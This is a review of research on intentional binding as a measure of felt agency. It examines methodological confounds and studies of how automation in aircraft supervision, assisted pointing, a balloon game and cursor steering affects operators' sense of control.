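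Whether voluntary presses show binding can also depend on the baseline. In the virtual-reality experiment, estimates after a voluntary press were no shorter than after a passive press, caused by the experimenter's push, whether the bulb was 45 centimetres or 4.5 metres away. Estimates after both kinds of press were shorter than when the bulb came on without a press, so voluntary presses showed binding only against the no-press baseline. Only comparison with the passive press comes close to isolating intention, because the no-press baseline also removes the movement and the touch of the button.

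This problem arises whenever a study compares two levels of automation. At the higher level, the participant may have less to do and a different display to watch, and either might change how long an interval seems. Longer estimates at that level would indicate weaker binding only if estimates after a passive movement had not lengthened as much.

### What makes binding stronger or weaker

*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 75 published studies that used the clock. It reports a modest effect for action binding and a large one for outcome binding, which was also the larger effect in the 2002 experiment. The meta-analysis covers only published work, so the true effects may be smaller if null results went unpublished.

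Action binding was stronger for more voluntary actions than for less voluntary control conditions. Outcome binding also depended on how voluntary the action was, but it varied with the delay, the sense through which people perceived the outcome, and whether the outcome was pleasant or unpleasant as well. *Influence of arousal on intentional binding* reports that an earlier meta-analysis of 78 studies by Tanaka and co-workers made a similar distinction. In that analysis, action binding depended more on whether people could control when the outcome occurred, and outcome binding more on whether they could predict it. On that reading, outcome binding, the larger part of binding, is less closely tied to control.

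Researchers adopted binding as a measure partly to avoid self-serving answers, but it also varies with how pleasant the outcome is. Mariano, Devoto and Zapparoli (2025), in *Feeling in control when things go well*, found stronger binding for positive outcomes than for negative ones, though the pattern reversed for some outcomes, such as morally charged or physically unpleasant ones. Their meta-analysis covered 21 studies and more than a thousand participants, according to Fundação Bial's *Did you know the control you feel influences your action* (2025). *It's Not My Fault* reports an experiment with monetary gains and losses in which binding, compared with neutral outcomes, was weaker for negative outcomes but no stronger for positive ones. Participants seem to have distanced themselves from losses rather than claimed the gains. Either the feeling of agency is itself self-serving, or a bad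 outcome changes the perception of time directly, and researchers cannot tell which from timing judgements alone.

A new machine often changes several of these things at once. It may respond sooner, replace a beep with a flash, and fail less often. Any of these changes could alter the binding that researchers measure, even if the user's part in the task stayed the same.

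## Whether perceived time measures agency at all

Many researchers now doubt the explanation implied by the name "intentional binding", that an act and its effect seem closer in time because the person intended the act. Some think any cause seems closer to its effect, whether or not anybody intended it, and others suspect that the result comes from how experimenters collect and compare the timing judgements. If either group is right, two versions of a machine could produce different amounts of binding even though their users felt equally in control.

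### Causes that nobody intended

When someone presses a key and hears a tone, the press is both something they intended and the cause of the tone. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, Buehner (2012) separated intention from causation by having a machine press the key in one condition. Whether the participant or the machine pressed it, the interval before the tone seemed shorter than an interval between two causally unrelated events, so binding does not require an intention. In *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*, Hoerl and colleagues (2020) compare this with another effect, in which people who believe that the later of two events caused the earlier one perceive them in the reverse order. In both cases, a belief about causes may be altering the perceived timing of events.

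Intention may still make a delay seem shorter than causation alone does. Lorimer, McCormack and colleagues (2020), in *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, found that delays seemed shorter to people who had caused the outcome than to people who had watched an experimenter cause it. The odds of a higher estimate were 1.26 times as great after the experimenter's act as after the person's own. Delays between unrelated events seemed longest. But the people who watched neither moved nor felt a button under their finger, and either difference could explain why the delays seemed longer to them.

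Suzuki and colleagues tried to remove such differences in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). Participants in virtual reality either pressed a virtual key or watched a pre-recorded press that matched a real one in place and timing, and a tone followed in both cases. Binding was equally strong with and without the intentional act. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by a member of the team, explains the result as causal binding, in which the brain draws together any sensations it attributes to a common cause.

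Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding – Is it just causal binding?*, failed to reproduce this result, first with a similar design and then with the original one. With the similar design, intervals seemed shorter on active trials than on passive ones, as they did in a further experiment that kept the interval constant within each block of trials. They concluded that intentions, not causality, produce binding.

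In the same year, another laboratory concluded the opposite. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared three triggers that participants could predict about equally well: a voluntary movement, a passive movement and an external event such as a sound. The interval to the outcome seemed no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one, but it seemed shorter after either movement than after the external event. The virtual-reality light-bulb experiment, by some of the same researchers, gave the same pattern. They attribute this pattern to prediction and to the way the brain combines sensations.

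The causal account therefore explains why binding occurs without intention, but the evidence is divided on whether intention strengthens it. Competent laboratories have made the right comparison, between voluntary and passive presses, and found opposite results.

### Pressing in one condition and watching in the other

Many binding studies compare trials in which people press a key with trials in which they only watch or listen. Movement alone can distort perceived time, so a difference between these trials may not come from agency. *Intentional Binding – Merely A Procedural Confound?* (Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters.

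In the first experiment, 40 people pressed a key, and a white shape on the screen turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. On comparison trials, a white shape appeared and then turned yellow without a key press. Participants then held down the space bar to reproduce the interval. On average, they held it 149 milliseconds too briefly after pressing the key and 79 milliseconds too briefly after only watching. The difference of 70 milliseconds is a typical binding effect.

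In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In one, the press turned a white shape yellow as before. In the other, they chose a shape that had been changing colour at random, and the press triggered one more change, which looked as though it would have happened anyway. Participants rated their responsibility for the change at 79 out of 100 in the first condition and 26 in the second. Yet they reproduced the intervals 131 milliseconds too short in the first condition and 143 in the second, whereas binding would have shortened the first more. In an unplanned analysis, Gutzeit and colleagues calculated that the data were 7.4 times as likely if there was no binding as if there was binding of the usual size.

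The experiment is unusually informative because the movement and the participants' actual control were the same in both conditions, but their judgement of agency differed greatly. It also counts against the causal account, since participants saw the press as a cause in only one condition. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people may simply perceive events as closer together in time when they belong to one episode, such as a trial in an experiment.

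A rating of 26 is above zero, so some remaining sense of agency might have produced binding in both conditions. Gutzeit and colleagues therefore looked separately at ten participants whose ratings of responsibility for the apparently random change averaged only 5. They found no binding there either, but ten people are too few to be conclusive. The results also may not apply to the clock method, which may measure something else.

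### Attention on the clock face

Attention may distort the times people report with the clock method. When people are unsure where an object is, they tend to place it where their attention is, and a fast-moving clock hand is hard to locate. Cao (2023), in *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgement*, proposed that pressing a key draws attention to the rim of the clock before the tone sounds. People would then report an earlier clock position for the tone even if they heard it at the same moment as usual.

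To measure attention, Cao flashed a faint disc beside the moving clock hand on some trials and asked whether participants had seen it. When the computer played a tone without warning, participants detected few discs before the tone and many after it. When they triggered the tone themselves, detection was already high at the press, peaked just before the tone and then fell. Outcome binding was 113 milliseconds in this experiment, which analysed data from 18 people. The pattern recurred in a second experiment in which an eye tracker confirmed that participants kept looking at the centre of the clock.

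Cao then replaced the unannounced tone with one that came 250 milliseconds after a brief vibration of the finger. The vibration gave the same warning as a key press, but participants did nothing. After the vibration, they placed the tone 41 milliseconds too early, compared with 65 milliseconds after a key press. This difference was not significant with 39 participants. A warning alone produced most of the shift that other experimenters might have attributed to agency.

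Cao also predicted participants' answers from attention alone, by averaging the clock positions and giving more weight to those where participants had detected more discs. This method predicted 76 of the 113 milliseconds of outcome binding in the first experiment and 41 of the 94 in the second. In a fourth experiment, it predicted 11 of the 24 milliseconds of action binding. The remainder may be a real change in perceived time, or it may reflect attention at places and moments that Cao did not measure. Binding also occurs in experiments without a clock, so shifts of attention around a clock face cannot fully explain it.

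Other events that catch the eye have a similar influence. Gutzeit and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwarz and Weller briefly changed the colour of the clock hand. Participants' timing judgements shifted towards the colour change, which reversed the usual binding effect when the change was suitably timed. A flashing indicator on a control panel might shift timing judgements in the same way.

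### Memory, and people who show the reverse

People have to remember an interval to estimate it. They often remember short intervals as longer than they were and long ones as shorter, so their estimates cluster towards the middle. In the second Gutzeit experiment, for example, the real intervals differed by up to 400 milliseconds, but people's reproductions differed by only about 150. If moving made an interval easier to remember, their estimates would change without any change in agency.

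*Sense of Agency: Towards Empirically Driven Measures and Understanding* describes a test with longer, goal-directed actions. Participants either moved a dot to a target of their choice or watched it move, then estimated the time between two tones. In one version, both tones came after the movement ended, and in the other, they marked its start and end. Participants reported more agency when they had moved the dot themselves, but neither set of estimates followed the pattern expected of a measure of agency. The researchers consider memory as one possible explanation.

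In *Individual differences in the Temporal Binding effect*, Hemmer and Saad reanalysed ten data sets to see whether binding occurs in everyone, and found that people consistently differed. For two of the sets, they used a statistical model to separate real differences from measurement noise. They estimated that up to 40 per cent of people had a true effect in the opposite direction, so that an interval seemed longer to them after they had acted.

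Several processes probably influence the estimates, and their balance varies from person to person, since it is hard to believe that two people in five feel less agency over their own key presses than over events they merely observe. A group average could still respond to changes in agency, but an individual's binding score is a poor guide to how much control that person feels. Using such scores to identify operators who feel detached from their equipment, for instance, would be a mistake.

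### Binding and control ratings

If binding and control ratings both reflect the sense of agency, we might expect people who score high on one to score high on the other. Dewey and Knoblich tested this with 78 people in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (2014). Participants reproduced the interval between a key press and a tone, or between two tones that the computer played. After each block of key presses, they used a nine-point scale to rate how confident they were that they had produced the tones.

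Binding was clearly present, and people who showed a lot of it at one delay tended to show a lot at the others (correlations of 0.41 to 0.72). But it correlated only weakly with the ratings from the same task (0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at delays of 200, 400 and 1,200 milliseconds), and none of these correlations was significant. Even the largest would mean that the two measures share about 3 per cent of their variation. Binding also did not correlate with sensory attenuation, the weakening of sensations that people produce themselves, which some researchers use as another implicit measure of agency.

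In this task, however, there was little doubt about who had caused the tones. Differences between people's ratings may have reflected how they use a nine-point scale more than how much agency they felt. Two measures can also rise and fall together across situations without ranking people in the same order. Dewey and Knoblich describe a more telling experiment by Obhi and Hall, in which one person started a movement and another was passively moved along with them. Both showed binding, but only the person who had started the movement reported agency.

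*Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) raises a similar problem about learning. Participants played farmers who had to discover the best moment to harvest a crop. Each key press produced a tone, and participants estimated the delay between the two before learning whether they had harvested too early, too late or on time. Binding decreased as they settled on a waiting time, but only when the feedback was lenient, so that imprecise timing often still earned a reward. It did not decrease when the feedback arrived together with the tone, which gave participants a reason to attend to the tone.

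Earlier studies had linked better performance with higher control ratings. Seghezzi and colleagues collected no ratings, so they did not show binding and ratings diverging in the same people. But binding fell when feedback was lenient, which probably made participants feel successful, and one would expect that to raise ratings. Perhaps people feel less agency as a skill becomes routine. They may also just pay less attention to a tone that gives them no information, which would explain why the decrease disappeared when the tone mattered.

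Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, collected both measures on every trial. Participants in a virtual-reality headset pressed a button to switch on a light bulb, or an experimenter pressed their finger down. In one experiment their virtual hands stayed still, and in the other, with new participants, the hands moved with their own. Each experiment recruited 35 people. In both, ratings of having caused the light were much higher after an active press. The time estimates depended on the hands and the delay:

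| Delay | Still virtual hands | Moving virtual hands |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | No difference between active and passive | Shorter after an active press (binding) |
| 400 ms | Longer after an active press | No difference |
| 600 ms | Longer after an active press | Longer after an active press |

Mariano and colleagues conclude that a responsive avatar supports the implicit sense of agency. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Only the second group practised in front of a virtual mirror and answered by touching a virtual panel. The second group's active estimates were lower than its passive ones at the shortest delay and higher at the longest, so participants told the delays apart better when they had pressed the button themselves. This could reflect attention or memory rather than a sense of agency.

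One of the study's twelve correlations between ratings and time estimates was significant. Among people with moving hands, those who gave shorter estimates after an active press at 200 milliseconds also reported more agency (a correlation of magnitude 0.48). But this correlation used active estimates without subtracting passive ones, so it does not directly link ratings with binding.

Seghezzi and colleagues note that several other studies have found a positive correlation between binding and agency ratings, while others have found weak or inconsistent correlations. Defenders of binding can reply that it reflects the feeling of agency while ratings reflect the judgement, and that the two can differ. This reply is reasonable, but researchers who use it to discount disagreement with ratings cannot then cite agreement as support for binding. They need other evidence that binding reflects a feeling.

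### What may be left for intention

Seghezzi and colleagues, who include one of the discoverers of binding, accept that binding may occur whenever people associate two events. They argue that a voluntary act can produce more binding than a matched control event, and that researchers should measure this difference.

Pooled data give this some support, since both the 2025 meta-analysis and the earlier one by Tanaka and co-workers found an effect of intentional action. But pooling studies cannot remove a flaw they share. The twitch in the original experiment, for instance, was unpredictable as well as unintended. Gutzeit and colleagues report that Kirsch and co-workers found no difference between voluntary and involuntary movements once both were equally predictable.

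The best evidence that perceived time measures agency comes from experiments that change what people believe or intend without changing the events. Gutzeit and colleagues cite two, both using the clock method. Desantis and co-workers led participants to believe either that they had produced a tone or that another person had. The other person always produced it, yet binding was stronger when participants believed they had. Lush and co-workers found stronger binding for voluntary acts than for movements that people experienced as involuntary after a hypnotic suggestion. Differences in movement or timing do not easily explain these results, though a belief might still change where people direct their attention. The Desantis experiment also shows that binding can increase when people falsely believe they caused an event, so even a perfect measure of felt agency would not reveal actual control.

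### Reading automation studies that rely on binding

If binding is weaker when a machine does more of the work, something about the two conditions affected people's timing judgements. The cause may not be agency if participants pressed a key at one level of automation and only watched at the other. Such a study repeats the comparison in the first Gutzeit experiment, where this difference alone was associated with 70 milliseconds of binding. Gutzeit and colleagues list ten studies whose baseline they distrust for this reason, including a 2012 study of automation by Berberian and colleagues.

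If participants did press a key at every level of automation, the effect should also have had the same delay and predictability at each level, and the display should have drawn attention to the same place at the same time. Each level also needs its own passive baseline. The strongest design would keep the key press and everything on the screen identical and change only what participants believed about the machine's role. Even then, the result would concern how much agency participants felt, and researchers would have to ask them questions to find out whether their judgement of agency had changed too.

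Equal binding at two levels of automation is not evidence that people felt equally responsible. In the second Gutzeit experiment, ratings of responsibility differed by 53 points while binding did not differ. Small samples weaken null results further. Gutzeit and colleagues cite a pooled effect for interval estimates of only 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment that tests everyone in both conditions needs about 90 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Most of the experiments described here had 40 or fewer, and the difference between two levels of automation is likely to be smaller than the difference between acting and not acting.

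## Felt control as a machine takes over more of the task

Research on agency and automation largely starts from one small experiment with a simulated aircraft. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at aircraft control, to supervise a flight and keep it clear of other traffic. The researchers collected control ratings as well as time estimates, so their conclusions do not depend entirely on binding.

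### Four ways to turn an aircraft

On each trial, a red circle appeared around another aircraft on the flight path. The participant or the system then chose a new heading, entered it and engaged it. A green light and a short sound marked the engagement, and a message 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds later showed whether the conflict was resolved. Participants estimated this last interval on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. The four levels of automation differed in who performed each step:

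| Level | Detects the conflict | Chooses the heading | Enters it with a scroll wheel | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | System | Person |
| 4 | System | System | System | System |

Participants did nine trials at each level, three with each delay, with the levels in random order. After each set of nine, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong causal involvement).

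With each increase in automation, time estimates lengthened, which suggests weaker binding, and ratings fell. Leaving aside overall differences between people and between delays, the level of automation accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in the estimates and 79 per cent in the ratings. Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's average estimate with their rating across the four levels, and the mean correlation was −0.84.

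They remark that the ratings followed "the facts of agency", but this depends on which outcome one has in mind. At the first three levels, the aircraft did not turn until the participant pressed the button. Participants therefore had as much control over whether it turned at level 3 as at level 1, yet their ratings of having caused the manoeuvre fell. By level 3, they had lost control over where it turned.

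### What the aircraft experiment can support

Thirteen participants were too few to balance the order of the four levels, which can be arranged in 24 ways, and each participant's average for a given level and delay came from only three estimates. The differences between levels were probably too large to be due to chance, but a sample this small gives a poor estimate of how large they would be in other people.

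At level 4 participants did not press a button and timed the interval from the green light and its sound, so the last step up in automation is confounded with the change from pressing to watching. The first three levels are better evidence, because participants' estimates differed even though they pressed the same button, saw the same light and waited through the same delays. However, what they did just before the press varied between levels. Someone who has just chosen a heading and dialled it in may pay less attention to the passing of time than someone who has been waiting to press a button.

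The pattern across delays is also odd. Binding in the original clock experiments faded as the delay grew, but in the aircraft experiment automation had no significant effect on estimates at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, and a clear effect at the two longer ones. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a "window of opportunity" that varies with the task. They may be right, but they proposed this to explain the result and did not test it separately. Automation may instead have changed how quickly time seemed to pass. If it stretched every estimate by 10 per cent, the change would be 225 milliseconds at the longest delay but only 75 at the shortest, which could easily go undetected with only three trials per person.

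The correlation of −0.84 does not show that estimates track felt control. Each participant's figure came from only four pairs of numbers, and two unrelated measures will give a correlation at least this strongly negative about 8 times in 100 with so few. It is certainly not luck that all 13 people came out near −0.84, but both measures changed steadily with automation, so they were bound to correlate. Time spent idle before the press would presumably have correlated with the ratings just as well. To show that estimates track felt control, researchers would need the two to vary together while the level of automation stayed the same. The two do not always move together. Working with an online artificial partner "enhances implicit and reduces explicit sense of agency", according to the title of a paper by Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026).

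The ratings are easier to interpret. Participants knew which steps they had performed and gave themselves less credit when they had performed fewer. They could have made that judgement by counting the steps, regardless of what they felt at the time.

### Help with a movement

The system in the aircraft experiment took over whole steps, but in 2012 Coyle, Moore and colleagues studied assisted movements in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*. Participants used a mouse to hit one of two targets, and the software pulled the pointer towards the nearer one. With mild or medium help, the software moved the pointer only while the hand was moving. With high help, once the pointer had left the starting area, it moved to the target even if the hand stopped. A beep followed the hit after 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay.

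Among the 24 people in the analysis, estimates were on average 16.8 milliseconds too short without help and 16.3 too short with mild help. They were 9.9 milliseconds too long with medium help and 4.5 too long with high help. Coyle and colleagues had expected a gradual loss of agency, but they concluded that there may be a tipping point below which a computer can help people without weakening their sense of agency.

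The overall difference between the four levels was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the tipping point depends on a single gap of 26 milliseconds between mild and medium help. It is also uncertain whether there was any binding for mild help to preserve, because the experiment had no passive baseline and the average error without help was little larger than its standard error of about 14 milliseconds. Participants' comments indicated that they noticed even the mild help, but nobody asked them to rate their control, so their judgement of agency may have fallen when their time estimates did not.

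Success may also hide the effect of assistance. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which people aimed at targets with a joystick that gave them low, medium or full control. Binding decreased as automation increased when people missed the target, but not when they hit it.

People can feel much less in control when a machine interferes with their movements. Virtual fixtures are guidance forces that keep an operator's hand close to a planned path. *SoftNash* (2025) compares a conventional fixture, six other versions and no guidance, with 12 participants. On a seven-point scale, felt agency averaged 2.05 with the conventional fixture and 6.37 without guidance. Among the softer versions, it rose from 3.68 at one setting to 5.39 at the next, after which softer guidance added little and accuracy began to decline. Participants found the work least demanding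 at about these two settings. They found it most demanding, but also felt most in control, with little or no guidance. The amount of help that makes work easiest may therefore differ from the amount that makes operators feel most in control.

In *Swarm UIs*, Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a group of small robots that serve as a computer interface. They compared nine levels of assistance, which differed in how autonomous the system was and how its modules coordinated. More assistance reduced users' sense of agency, and task difficulty did not change this effect. The predictability of the modules mattered only for the techniques that assisted least. The comparator model may explain this, since a user who directs the modules closely can predict what each movement will do, but has little basis for prediction when the system does most of the moving. If that is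 correct, designers cannot make up for extensive assistance just by making it more predictable. Berberian also worked on this study, so it does not confirm the aircraft experiment entirely independently, though the task is very different.

### When the operator has something else to think about

Automation often changes people's mental workload, which may itself affect their sense of agency. In an experiment by Hon and co-workers, people reported less agency when they had more to keep in mind. Howard and co-workers found that higher workload weakened binding when people acted themselves but made no difference when a computer acted.

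Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, added a case between acting freely and having the computer act. They divided 180 people into three groups. The first pressed a key whenever they liked, the second pressed it when the computer alerted them, and the third had the computer act for them. A tone followed 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds later, and participants reproduced the interval. During each trial they also had to remember either two letters or eight.

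People who chose when to press a key reproduced the interval 29 milliseconds too short on average. Those who pressed after an alert made it 31 milliseconds too long, and when the computer acted, people made it 84 milliseconds too long. The first two groups pressed the same key and heard the same tone, so the alert seems to have caused the difference between them. It may have reduced people's sense of agency or just given them one more event to attend to.

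The memory task affected only the group that received alerts. Their reproductions were on average 2 milliseconds too long when they had two letters to remember and 61 milliseconds too long when they had eight. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that remembering the letters competed with the main task for mental resources. If so, the memory task should also have affected the people who chose when to act, as it did in the earlier experiments. Zanatto and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect in that group to the long delays before the tone, but the group with alerts had the same delays. For now, the experiment is weak evidence about how workload and automation combine.

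They also recommend that a system give its instructions about two seconds before the user has to act, because errors after an alert were smallest when the delay exceeded two seconds. But that delay was between the key press and the tone. The experiment did not vary the time between the alert and the key press, so it cannot support the recommendation.

### Less felt control and less risk

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, asked whether automation makes people more cautious by reducing their sense of agency. They used a game in which each pump of an on-screen balloon earns a little money, but the player loses the money if the balloon bursts. They measured risk-taking by how much players pumped the balloons that did not burst.

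In the first experiment, 55 students either pressed a key for each pump of a balloon or started the computer pumping and let it continue until they stopped it. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. Students pumping by hand could pause to think at any balloon size, but the computer kept going, so some students may have stopped it early to be safe. The students did not rate how much control they felt, so the experiment cannot show whether felt control contributed to the difference.

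The second experiment, with 43 students, was better controlled. The computer did all the pumping, at ten pumps a second, and the participant always decided when to stop. The conditions differed only in how the inflation started. After each balloon, participants rated how much they had felt in control of the inflation, from 1 to 7.

| Automation | Who chose the key | Who chose the moment | If the participant did nothing | Average control rating |
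|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Participant | Participant | Inflation did not start | 5.12 |
| Low | Computer | Participant | Inflation did not start | 4.58 |
| Medium | Computer | Computer, within 2 seconds | Inflation started anyway | 4.10 |
| High | No key | Computer | Inflation started anyway | 3.77 |

At every level, participants could stop the balloon whenever they liked, so they always had the same means of controlling its final size. Their ratings of control still fell by more than a point. The largest single drop came when the computer told them which of two keys to press, even though the choice of key made no difference to the balloon.

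Risk-taking differed only slightly, with participants averaging 21.7 pumps with low automation, 21.2 with medium and 20.5 with high. At ten pumps a second, they stopped about an eighth of a second sooner with high automation than with low. With no automation, the number of pumps did not differ significantly from any other level, even though control ratings were highest. If feeling in control made people take more risks, they should have pumped the most in this condition.

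Chen and Zhang nevertheless conclude that the sense of agency completely accounts for the effect of automation on risk-taking. They base this on a mediation analysis, which splits the effect into a part that runs through the ratings and a part that does not. Leaving out constants and error terms, it fits two equations:

rating = a × level of automation

pumps = b × rating + c × level of automation

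The indirect effect (a × b), the part that runs through the ratings, was −0.44, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.52 to −0.36. The direct effect (c) was not significant.

The experiment supports a causal reading of *a* because the computer set the levels in random order. But it did not assign the ratings, so *b* is only a correlation. Participants rated their control after each balloon, and a balloon that had grown large without bursting may have made them feel more in control, in which case the pumps influenced the ratings. The analysis also pooled all participants' trials as if each trial came from a different person. Students who pump more and also tend to give high ratings would create a link between ratings and pumps even if neither affected the other. Pooling probably makes the interval too narrow as well.

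Chen and Zhang also report a direct effect of −0.001, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.34. The midpoint of that interval is 0.12, so one of the figures may be a misprint or on a different scale. A direct effect may exist even if it is not statistically significant.

A stronger test would change how much control people feel without changing what the machine does. Chen and Zhang cite two experiments that come close by varying the delay before feedback in the balloon game. Damen found that people took more risks when feedback was immediate. Karsh and colleagues found the same even when people did not notice the delay, so prompt feedback may encourage risk-taking whether or not it makes people feel more in control.

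The third experiment varied how dependable a warning system was. The warning appeared on 80, 50 or 20 per cent of trials, and the 51 participants knew the rate. With the most dependable system they rated their control at 3.91 and averaged 37.4 pumps, compared with 3.46 and 32.5 with the least dependable. The warning always came when the balloon was 45 to 55 per cent full, so a warning at the 20th pump meant that the balloon would burst between about the 36th and the 44th. Players who understood this could safely pump for longer. The extra pumps may therefore reflect better information rather than a taste for risk, and these players' actual control over their earnings had increased along with their ratings. Chen and Zhang note that Vantrepotte and co-workers found more agency with a less reliable system, but those researchers varied false alarms instead of missed warnings.

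### Deciding, carrying out or triggering

The aircraft experiment cannot show which stage matters most, because it always removed the stages in the same order. The system took over the choice of heading first and the button press last, so participants never chose the heading and left the system to engage it. Zanatto and co-workers separated the decisions in a later experiment, published in 2023. According to Chen and Zhang, people's sense of agency fell when they could not choose what to do or whether to do it, but not when they could not choose the timing.

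The balloon ratings fit this result reasonably well. They fell when the computer chose the key and again when it took over the timing, although at that point the balloon also began to inflate whether or not anyone pressed. They fell least when the key press was removed, because by then pressing had almost no effect.

Deciding therefore seems to matter most of the three stages. Triggering an action probably contributes to felt control mainly when it determines whether the action happens. Carrying out the action appears to be the easiest stage to hand over. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that users largely kept their sense of agency when a household robot acted autonomously, if they had programmed it themselves. The low ratings for the conventional virtual fixture are an important exception. The operator was still making the movement in that case, and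 a machine that pushes against a moving hand may feel much more intrusive than one that does the whole job.

It is also unsettled whether people feel more in control when they make the decisions themselves. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, participants steered around obstacles and sometimes could not choose the direction. Assistance had a positive effect overall, including when it spared them the effort of deciding. Making a choice may add to felt control only if the person is in a good position to make it.

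Much less is known about how a supervisor's felt control changes when the machine detects that something needs doing. The aircraft experiment doesn't answer this, because the system detected the conflict and drew the red circle even at the lowest level of automation. The warnings in the balloon game come closer to testing it, but they only added to what players could see for themselves.

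## When a machine's help makes people feel more in control

Control ratings usually fall as a machine takes over more of a task, but in some experiments they rise. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had people steer a dot while a computer secretly discarded some of their commands. With this help, participants reached the target sooner and felt more in control of the dot, although it responded to fewer of their commands.

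### A computer that drops the wrong turns

Seventeen students steered a white dot that moved across a large screen at constant speed. Each press of the right or left key turned its course by 10 degrees, and they had to get it into a square in one corner as quickly as possible. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each press. A long delay makes it easy to oversteer, because a person who sees no response keeps pressing.

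In half of the 60 trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the target, the computer ignored commands that would have turned it away. The experimenters had told participants only that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control. After each trial, participants rated how much control they had over the dot from 1 to 9.

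| Delay | Commands ignored on assisted trials | Time to reach the target with help | Control rating with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Shorter | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Shorter | Higher |

Only one participant noticed that the dot ignored many commands while it was heading for the target.

Wen and colleagues say that the help reduced participants' actual control by about 42 per cent, the average share of commands that the computer ignored. That is a reasonable measure of control over individual turns. But participants still had to steer the dot, and the help let them bring it to the square sooner. Those who judged their control by whether they could get the dot where they wanted it were therefore not necessarily mistaken. They could no longer turn the dot away from the target, but they had no reason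 to do so and would have noticed the loss only if the target had moved.

### Success as evidence of control

Wen and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to what they call goal-directed inference. Being in control should lead to reaching the goal, so people who reach it conclude that they were in control. In terms of cue integration, a delayed response makes the motor comparison less reliable, so people give more weight to success. The lack of an effect at 100 milliseconds seems to fit this account. However, the help did not significantly improve performance at that delay, so the result cannot show that participants would have disregarded extra success.

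The paper's subtitle claims that performance matters more than the link between action and feedback, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from a path analysis, which divides the influence of help and delay into a direct part and a part that runs through performance. On a standardised scale, the influence of help was 0.00 directly and 0.13 through performance, and the influence of delay was −0.25 directly and −0.11 through performance. Ignoring the signs, the direct parts add up to 0.25 and the indirect parts to 0.24, so they are almost equal. The model fitted the data perfectly, but it included every possible link and would have fitted any data from this design. Performance also doesn't fully explain how much control participants felt. With help and a 400-millisecond delay, they performed at least as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, yet they rated their control lower.

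Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, tested the effect of success more directly. Participants steered a dot that responded with a delay, guiding it past obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. They succeeded if the target was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue, so their steering was almost the same on both kinds of trial. They still rated their control higher after successes. The result changed how they judged steering they had already finished, though it may not have changed how the steering felt at the time.

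People take credit for success even when they know that something else contributed to it. Wen and colleagues describe a game by Metcalfe and Greene in which players used a mouse to catch falling Xs. In one condition, near misses counted as hits. Players' ratings of control followed their scores, although they knew that outside factors had largely produced the improvement.

People who are busy with another task may rely more on success to judge how much control they have. *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency* (2016) gave participants a second task while they steered. It concludes that people infer control from performance automatically but need attention to compare their actions with the effects. If so, an operator with several screens to watch might notice that all is going well but miss that the machine has stopped responding to their input.

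### How much help before ratings fall

The dot experiment compared help with no help. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help in steps up to complete machine control. Participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor on the centre of a white bar, which moved unpredictably from side to side and kept changing width. The computer changed the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed proportion:

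displayed error = (1 − *a*) × joystick error

Here *a* is the level of automation. If the joystick alone would have put the cursor 100 pixels right of centre, the cursor appeared 67 pixels right of centre at 33 per cent automation, 10 pixels at 90 per cent and on the centre at 100 per cent. At negative levels the computer increased the error, so at −66 per cent the cursor appeared 166 pixels off.

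Under the same formula, participants' joystick movements shifted the cursor a tenth as far at 90 per cent automation as under manual control, and had no effect at 100 per cent.

Ueda and colleagues ran two experiments with 30 people each, and both included manual control and full automation. Participants did not know about the automation. Each trial lasted 16.6 seconds. The cursor stayed hidden for the first five seconds so that participants would not see it start moving without them, and it disappeared again if they stopped moving it for more than a second. After each trial, they rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

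| Level of automation | Experiment | Control rating compared with manual control |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | First | Lower |
| −33% | First | No significant difference |
| 33% | First | Higher |
| 66% | First | No significant difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | Second | No significant difference |
| 95% | Second | Lower |
| 100% | Both | Lower |

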